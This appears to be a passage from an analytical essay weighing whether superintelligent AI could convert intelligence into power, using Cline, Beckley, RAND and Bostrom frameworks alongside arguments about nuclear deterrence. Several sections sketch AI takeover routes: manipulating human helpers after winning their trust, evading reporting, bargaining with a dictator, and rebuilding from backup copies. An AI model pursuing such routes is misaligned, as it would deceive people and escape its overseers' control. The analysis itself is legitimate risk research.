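Intelligence amplification has no close counterpart among the elements of national power. A state can improve its schools and staff colleges, but the results take decades and the graduates' intelligence remains within the human range. RAND's capacity for innovation concerns how readily an army changes its methods, not how intelligent its officers are. If AI makes the older frameworks inapplicable, it will probably be because of this capability.

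### What thinking does not supply

Bostrom's six capabilities are mostly skills for converting effort, money or other people's property into something the AI can use, and none is a stock of resources. Morgenthau's list also includes territory, raw materials, population and morale, and RAND's framework adds the pressure that other states exert. A clever actor does not automatically have territory or followers, though it might eventually gain them.

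Bostrom's book does discuss resources, but as things an AI would want. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, compares the six capabilities with his list of instrumental values, aims that would help an agent achieve almost any other aim. Two of these, cognitive enhancement and technological perfection, closely parallel the capabilities of intelligence amplification and technology research. Resource acquisition is also on the list of values. Bostrom expects the AI to acquire resources along the way, whereas a power scholar would count them at the start of a contest.

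The lists differ partly because Morgenthau and Bostrom asked different questions. Morgenthau wanted to know why some established states were stronger than others, and every state has land, people and some kind of government. Bostrom asked how something with none of these could get them, so it would be unfair to fault him for leaving out territory. But his list is not a complete account of power, because it omits most of what states use to make each other give way.

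Legitimacy is the hardest of the missing elements to acquire through skill. South Vietnam's government had money, weapons and American planners, but many villagers still would not defend it. An AI might persuade people that its orders were legitimate. It might instead work through a government they already accepted, but it would then depend on that government's standing, which could collapse if people found out that the AI was giving the orders.

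Bostrom treats opponents separately from the six capabilities. He argues that a patient system with no intelligent opposition could start with modest abilities and eventually acquire all the rest. If other agents have conflicting goals, its success depends on how its abilities and resources compare with theirs. This role for opponents is close to RAND's idea of external constraints.

### Scoring a brilliant actor with few resources

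Cline, Beckley and the RAND researchers did not design their measures for AI, so the implications for an actor with superb cognition and little else are inferred from how the measures work. The numbers in the examples are invented unless they come from a published formula.

Wang Defa's additive index gives technology 20 per cent of the weight and political power 7 per cent. An actor with full marks for both and zero for everything else would score only 27 out of 100, however far its abilities exceeded the level needed for full marks.

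Cline's formula multiplies material points by strategic purpose plus will. Suppose the actor has 5 material points and the highest multiplier he allowed, which was 2. It scores 10, while a state with 200 points and a multiplier of 1.2 scores 240. Without the cap, the multiplier it would need to draw level is

$$\frac{240}{5} = 48$$

No government plans 48 times as well as another, so Cline had no reason to consider such a number. It is unknown whether an AI could, and unclear what planning "48 times as well" would mean.

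Beckley's approach starts with the costs of thinking. The actor has to pay for computing, which is its production cost. The people whose cooperation it needs want wages or other benefits, much as citizens expect welfare. The actor also has to protect itself against theft, sabotage and being switched off.

His proxy for net resources, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, cannot measure this. Imagine a company that adds 50 billion dollars of value a year with 5,000 employees, or 10 million dollars each. In the units used earlier for countries, trillions of dollars times thousands of dollars per head, it scores

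$$0.05 \times 10{,}000 = 500$$

That is higher than the 320 for a country with an 8-trillion-dollar economy and 200 million people. For an AI with no population, the calculation would require dividing by zero. An analyst has to subtract each cost separately for these actors.

Suppose an AI earns 100 million dollars a year and spends 60 million on computing, 20 million on human helpers and 15 million on security. That leaves 5 million for gaining influence. If its computing costs halve, it has 35 million, seven times as much, even though it is no more intelligent. An actor that barely covers its costs could therefore benefit more from cheaper computing than from greater intelligence.

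Computing has been a large cost of developing AI. Daniels and Chang report that the computing used in the largest AI training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between 2012 and the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. An actor with superb cognition but few resources would therefore be unusual, and could exist mainly because someone else had paid for the cognition.

RAND's framework leads an analyst to ask who supplies the resources and who carries out the orders, though it gives no score. It assumes that a society's scientific advances become national power only if the country has at least a minimally efficient state. A brilliant actor might rate highly on innovation and on matching means to ends but still have no budget, no soldiers and nobody obliged to obey it.

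### A state, a company or the AI itself

Under Cline's formula, a state gains the most from a given improvement in cognition. If it has 400 material points, raising its multiplier from 1.0 to 1.2 adds 80 points, which is eight times the total score of the actor with 5 points and the maximum multiplier. The state also already has officials to carry out plans and tax revenue to pay for computing. But the gain depends on those officials acting on the AI's advice, and the offset strategies showed how slowly armed services change even when their leaders want them to.

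Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would answer any state's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. If they are right, a state's security costs will rise as its lead grows, so its net resources will grow less than its ability. That depends on sabotage staying easier than defence, but a state with much better AI might be able to change this.

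A company has much less control over the other stages, since it needs chips from suppliers and permission from governments. When the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the company's cognitive lead did not help it refuse. A company also earns money by selling access to its AI, so its customers share the multiplier. Some of those customers are states with far larger material bases, and they could gain more power from the product than the company does.

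A company that kept its best system for itself would have a private advantage in planning and research, but it would give up the revenue that pays for the computing unless it found another way to earn money with the system. It could trade in financial markets, for example, but it would still need markets and courts that let it keep its profits.

An AI pursuing its own goals has the smallest base. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, such an AI would rely on humans to act in the physical world and on human industry for energy and hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described how an AI might work around these limits in a well-known scenario that Bostrom retells. The AI designs molecules that will assemble into a simple machine, orders the parts from commercial laboratories by email, and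 finds one person it can pay or fool into mixing them. The machine then helps build better ones.

On RAND's questions, laboratories supply the equipment, a courier delivers the parts, and the stranger obeys because of money or a good story. The AI contributes the design. The scenario needs very few people, but only because the design works almost at once and soon replaces human industry. If the AI had to test hundreds of versions, it would need more money and helpers, and more people could notice. (Whether one pair of human hands would really be enough is part of the dispute over intelligence and power.)

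Helpers are a security cost as well as an expense. Suppose each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting the AI. The chance that nobody does is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 \quad \text{with ten helpers, and} \quad 0.95^{40} \approx 0.13 \quad \text{with forty}$$

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that an AI could improve these odds by winning a person's trust before trying to manipulate them, or by nudging only people who were already hesitating between two actions. Most of the people who helped the AI might not know they were doing so.

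The same paper describes a shorter route, in which an AI offers a dictator technological or political advantages in return for actions that further its goals. This would give the AI indirect use of an army, a treasury and a police force, much as Cortés gained the use of Tlaxcala's warriors, and so a large base for its multiplier. But the dictator could back out as long as he controlled the electricity, so the AI's power would depend on how far it could influence him and on whether his officers kept obeying.

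### Where the comparison breaks down

These frameworks were built to compare states, and some of their elements may matter less to an AI. A small population weakens a country, which needs workers and soldiers, but an AI would need fewer people if its copies could do most of that work. It would also need no food, and its morale might not suffer in a long war. However, the element an AI needs most might be access to data centres, which their owners can shut, and no standard index includes it.

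Industrialisation similarly changed what analysts had to count when assessing a state's power. Daniels and Chang observe that before industrialisation, a group's military power depended mostly on how many soldiers it could raise.

The evidence behind the frameworks also comes only from contests between people. Cline capped purpose and will at levels he could imagine in a government, and every war in Beckley's tests had human planners on both sides. Such data can show how much a somewhat better general staff helps. Bostrom describes a much larger difference in intelligence, which he compares to the gap between an average person and a beetle. The frameworks could badly underrate an actor that far ahead, but the lack of data on such an actor is not evidence that its extra intelligence would bring extra power.

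Finally, an index treats resources as fixed while the contest takes place. That is reasonable for a state, which cannot double its population during a crisis. An AI might be able to rent more computing within minutes, and Daniels and Chang point out that computing flows across borders more easily than many traded goods. Even on Cline's formula, an actor that starts with 5 material points and a multiplier of 2 needs only 120 points to match the state that scores 240. If its material base doubled every year, it would get there in

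$$\log_2\left(\frac{120}{5}\right) \approx 4.6 \text{ years}$$

Steady doubling is a strong assumption, since power stations and chip factories take years to build, which would give opponents time to respond. How quickly the base can grow and how soon anyone notices may therefore matter more than the initial score.

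## Arguments over whether intelligence converts into control more easily than other resources

Yudkowsky and Bostrom think an AI could use intelligence to acquire almost any other resource, which would make intelligence more fungible than money. An AI that doubled its material base every year, for example, would be converting its intelligence into the resources it lacked. Critics of this view think human power comes mostly from tools, institutions and cooperation, which a new AI would not automatically have, however intelligent it was.

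### Intelligence as the source of other resources

*The Power of Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization he helped to found, argues that intelligence converts into control more easily than other resources do. Yudkowsky answers people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or who ask where an AI would get money, by pointing out that humans started with neither guns nor money and invented both. Intelligence has also produced nuclear deterrents and trade agreements, whereas a nuclear deterrent can't produce a trade agreement.

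He also compares humans with other animals. Predators evolved teeth and claws, their prey evolved shells and poison, and no species won everywhere. Humans won by making spears and traps, and later fences and rifles, so the strength of an animal's bite no longer decided the contest. An intelligent actor can therefore choose a contest in which its own resources count and its opponent's do not. Bostrom points out that gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide.

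*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds a comparison with chess. Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, could give an ordinary player a rook and still win. The greater the gap in skill, the more pieces the stronger player can give away. Even in chess there is a limit, though, because a player with only a king cannot checkmate anyone. Chess also differs from a war or a negotiation because its rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board.

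The comparison with other species is the best evidence for this view, because humans control them so completely. But modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years and began farming only about 12,000 years ago. For most of that time they were fairly rare, although their brains were about as large as ours. Most of the later change came from knowledge that people passed on and improved. Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that chimpanzees had just as long and accumulated very little knowledge, and that an AI would not have to wait for knowledge to build up, because companies train it on much of what people have written.

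Humans can also anticipate a rival and plan against it, whereas other species never understood the threat that humans posed. Wolves made no effort to stop the first villages because they could not foresee that villages would lead to rifles.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) attribute human power to tools rather than brains. A person today has about the same brain as a Stone Age hunter but can fly across an ocean. They therefore distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing, but they see AI as a tool that people can control, so those capabilities would add to its users' power. They also expect working with AI and controlling it to make up a growing share of people's jobs (summarised in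 Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that AI can do much better than people at some tasks that matter for power. They think trained forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone could predict about politics, because so much of it depends on chance. They similarly predict that AI won't be much better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

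The forecasting prediction looks doubtful. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that by February 2026 AI could forecast world events about as accurately as experts. Models have improved since then. The persuasion prediction is harder to check. AI has been more persuasive than champion debaters in experiments, but the people in those experiments did not have to make a serious sacrifice.

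*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that people could not have invented their tools without intelligence. It also criticises Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will not be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. If every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it, the claim is true by definition. In chess, a person working with a computer could once beat the computer alone, but since about 2013 the person has added nothing.

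Chess also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Programs have outplayed every human for about two decades without gaining any control over the game's organisers, who decide when the programs play. But a chess program can only play chess, so its lack of power is weak evidence about a more general system.

### Authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) starts with the problem of defining intelligence. If it is the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, Stalin may have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people do not have the most of it, since, as Patel writes, "the physicists are not running the world."

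Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. An American president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate. He thinks games such as Go give a false impression of power because their rules reward strategic reasoning and little else. He accepts that an AI could seek power, but doubts that training models to write code makes them much better at getting it.

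Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals but strongly correlated with success among nations. The national correlation is weak evidence that IQ causes national success, because rich countries have better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores. Patel concludes that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary markets, and that no single AI will outthink everyone.

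Patel's evidence about powerful individuals has a statistical weakness, because people differ from one another in intelligence far less than a superintelligent AI would differ from them. Similarly, height is useful in basketball, but it is a poor guide to which professional players are best because nearly all of them are tall. In the comments on Patel's essay, one reader asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and another suggests that the relevant comparison is between humans and lions.

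*AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that powerful people get extra intelligence by hiring the physicists. This is true, but they can hire them because they already have money and authority, which fits Patel's account at least as well as the paper's.

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus argues that other people are the main source of what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called "friction", the many things that go wrong between a plan and its result. Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine with a small circle of advisers. Informants, spies and officers reported what they thought he wanted to hear, and he badly misjudged how hard Ukrainians would fight. An AI that depended on human helpers could be misled in the same way. Uber and Lyft drivers have already worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares.

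Elkus says such examples do not decisively refute stories of an AI takeover. A better analyst might have noticed that the reports Putin received were too similar and too cheerful, but would still have needed somebody in Ukraine to tell them the truth.

### Copies that work as a group

Another reader of Patel's essay accepts that groups matter more than individuals, but points out that an AI can become a group by copying itself. A single human on the savannah is not very powerful either, so this reader treats the comparison between humans and other species as one between groups. Read that way, it supports both Patel's claim that lone geniuses rarely rule and Yudkowsky's claim that intelligence brings control.

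A company can copy a trained model cheaply and almost at once. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a small civilisation of AI minds exists as soon as a company runs a new model in its data centres. A population of AIs can grow as much in minutes as a human population does in centuries. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no cleverer than people might defeat humanity by coming to rival it in numbers and resources.

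The copies could also share everything they learned. One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version of Patel's essay imagines thousands of them combining a physicist's knowledge with a politician's feel for people. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so a thousand of them may be worth much less than a thousand different experts. They also need computers, which somebody has to own and supply with electricity. The copies may trust one another, but Patel was writing about the public's trust, which they would still have to earn.

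One commenter on Patel's essay questions whether outthinking people is different from outcompeting them. Amazon beats its rivals partly because people throughout the company think hard about warehouses and prices. But other people can respond to a firm more easily than to a hidden AI. A firm has a registered address, a bank account and managers whom a court can summon, and a hidden AI would have none of these. The US government needed only a letter to make Anthropic withdraw its models. An economy that came to depend on thousands of automated firms might also be hard to change, even if a court could close any one of them.

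### Playing better, or choosing a better game

Baldwin gives two explanations for failure, bad play and the wrong cards for the game. Intelligence would help most with bad play. A more intelligent Putin might have asked for honest reports, and a more intelligent American army might have put more soldiers in Vietnamese villages.

Intelligence can also help an actor choose a contest that suits it better. In the wars Arreguín-Toft studied, weak sides did much better when they fought differently from the strong side. However, the opponent can also influence the choice of contest. An AI may prefer to compete through hacking or argument, but its owner can turn the conflict into a contest over who controls the electricity.

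Skill does not change the resources an actor starts with. The only American planes near the *Pueblo* in 1968 were nuclear-armed, and greater intelligence would not have given the Americans any others at that moment. Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent actor can make new resources, as people made guns. That takes time, so the disagreement is partly about how long an actor has before it needs them.

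### A model with two inputs

A simple formula shows what each side is assuming. Let $I$ be an actor's intelligence, $K$ everything else it needs (money, equipment, access, helpers, legitimacy) and $Y$ its control over events. One possible relationship is

$$Y = \frac{2IK}{I + K}$$

With this formula, a shortage of one input limits how much the other can raise $Y$. If $K$ is 1, raising $I$ from 1 to 10 raises $Y$ from 1 to 1.82. Raising $I$ to 1,000 brings $Y$ to just under 2, and no amount of intelligence can bring it to 2, because the actor lacks the means to carry out better plans.

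If one input can substitute for the other more easily, a better formula might be

$$Y = \sqrt{IK}$$

| Intelligence ($I$), with $K = 1$ | $Y$ when inputs substitute poorly | $Y$ when they substitute more easily |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 31.6 |

Patel and Elkus write as if something like the middle column were true, while Yudkowsky writes as if the right-hand column were closer to the truth. Nobody has measured which is more realistic, and the answer probably varies by task. An AI may need little besides skill to steal money through a software flaw, but it would need officials and police to govern a city, however skilled it was.

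The first formula also treats the two inputs alike, so a shortage of intelligence is as limiting as a shortage of resources. A state with 100 units of $K$ and an $I$ of 1 has a $Y$ of only 1.98. If AI doubled the state's intelligence, its $Y$ would rise to

$$\frac{2 \times 2 \times 100}{2 + 100} \approx 3.9$$

That is nearly twice what the actor with an $I$ of 1,000 can achieve with one unit of $K$. If inputs are poor substitutes for each other, modest improvements in AI are worth more to well-equipped states and companies than enormous improvements are to an AI with almost no other resources.

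### How fast the other inputs can grow

So far $K$ has been fixed. Suppose instead that the actor turns its control into more resources, adding $s$ units of $K$ a year for each unit of $Y$. With the first formula, $K$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = sY = \frac{2sIK}{I + K}$$

Starting from $K = 1$, the time needed to reach a given $K$ is

$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\left(\ln K + \frac{K - 1}{I}\right)$$

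The next table shows how many years an actor takes to increase its resources a hundredfold when $s$ is 0.1. For the second formula, the time is $2(\sqrt{K} - 1)/(s\sqrt{I})$.

| Intelligence ($I$) | Years when inputs substitute poorly | Years when they substitute more easily |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 518 | 180 |
| 10 | 73 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 5.7 |

Time makes intelligence much more valuable, even when inputs substitute poorly. An $I$ of 1,000 only doubled the actor's control at the start, but it cuts the time needed to grow a hundredfold from 518 years to 24. Even unlimited intelligence would only reduce this to 23 years, because the actor can't turn what it has into new resources any faster. Only a higher $s$ would shorten the wait further. If $s$ were 1 instead of 0.1, the wait would be about two years.

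The main uncertainty is therefore how far intelligence can raise $s$. An article in Understanding AI uses rocket design as an example. A million AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people could finish the design very quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test the rocket. Better simulations might reduce the number of tests, and robots might build faster than people. Software needs much less physical work, so an AI could probably increase its income from software faster than its number of factories.

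Other people may also stop the actor before it has finished growing. If they had a 5 per cent chance of doing so each year, its chances of lasting long enough would be

$$0.95^{24} \approx 0.29 \quad \text{or} \quad 0.95^{5.7} \approx 0.75$$

depending on which formula is right. The real chance would not stay constant, since a growing AI is easier to notice but harder to stop. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to speed up change so much that human institutions, which rely on long deliberation and trial and error, will not have time to respond. In that case, the annual chance of stopping the AI might matter less than how many months a government needs to reach a decision.

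### From a lead in AI to dominance

Most recent writing on decisive strategic advantage is about states, which start with plenty of $K$. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the leader in AI will gain such an advantage. Its proponents expect this to happen in three steps. First, AI takes over AI research, so a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. Then the leader uses its AI to develop and build weapons and defences that rivals can't match. Finally, it disables its rivals, or threatens to, and stops their AI programmes.

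*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the AI race, assumes that the first country with AI that can do nearly all cognitive work completely dominates the other in every area. The model can show how governments would behave if they believed this, but not whether it is true.

A lead could grow because the same head start in time gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. A country six months behind has about 71 per cent of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only one sixty-fourth if it doubles every month. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, thinks current methods would take months or years to produce a strongly superintelligent system, rather than the hours or weeks some early writers imagined. Several projects could then speed up together without any getting far ahead.

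Rivals might also steal AI models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short. But a stolen model would help a country only if it had enough computers to run it, so a lead in hardware might last longer than a lead in software.

Armed forces then have to learn to use what AI gives them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no help if "your jaw is wired shut". They write that American AI computers could already produce in a day several times as much text as all the books ever written, but that nobody had found a way to use this output to change the foundations of national power. That was in February 2026, before much of that year's progress. The admission is more credible coming from OpenAI, which has commercial reasons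 to stress AI's importance.

### Whether nuclear retaliation would still deter

A country with much better weapons could still lose its cities to a rival's surviving missiles. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a first strike would look worthwhile. If $\pi$ is the probability that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal, $D$ the damage if it fails and $c$ the cost of trying, winning must be worth at least

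$$V = \frac{c + (1 - \pi)D}{\pi}$$

Suppose $c$ is 1 and $D$ is 100. If the strike has an even chance of success, winning must be worth at least 102. If AI raised the chance to 99 per cent, that threshold would fall to about 2. But if the damage were 10,000, the threshold would be about 102 even with a 99 per cent chance of success. A leader who regards the loss of several cities as almost unlimited damage would need to be nearly certain of success before striking.

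That is the main argument of Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani. In a summary of their interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, they argue that a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would still leave enough to do unacceptable damage. China has about 600 warheads, so 5 per cent would be 30. Even if an attacker had a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, the chance of stopping all of them would be

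$$0.999^{600} \approx 0.55$$

if the chances were independent. They would probably not be, since one failure in the plan could save many warheads at once, and one good sensor could expose many.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. It argues that a country with a lead could then afford projects on a scale that now looks absurd, and that its rivals could not build countermeasures in time. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile soon after launch with current technology. A tenfold fall in cost would help, but the United States would still have to build and launch the interceptors.

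Slow construction also hurts the defender. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 that research would have advanced as far as it normally would in a century, and submarines built to stay hidden for decades might already be easy to find. An attacker would still have to build the new sensors and place them across the oceans, which would give the other side some warning.

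The political scientist James Fearon, whose work Rendall and colleagues discuss, thinks a nuclear state could use countermeasures to defeat attempts to disarm it, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Decoys, for instance, are cheap, and each one forces the attacker to find and hit another target.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could improve its forces in response. Russia has far more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might keep its weapons while its economy and other forces became obsolete. The paper also concludes that smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm or pressure.

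Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on what its owner is willing to do. Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner could plausibly be willing to use it to halt everyone else's technological progress. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. An AI lead could still be dangerous even if it never became decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that states afraid of losing their weapons may treat ambiguous signals as the start of an attack.

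An AI with its own goals might be harder to deter than a government. In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, one reader argues that such an AI could accept the loss of 99 per cent of its side in a nuclear war, because backup copies could rebuild. But the backups could run only if the surviving 1 per cent included computers, working power stations and a way to repair them.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. If so, the lack of any known method is weak evidence that none exists. But the comparison doesn't show that a method exists, and a superintelligence would face the same physical limits as everyone else. It could not, for example, destroy a submarine without getting a weapon to it.
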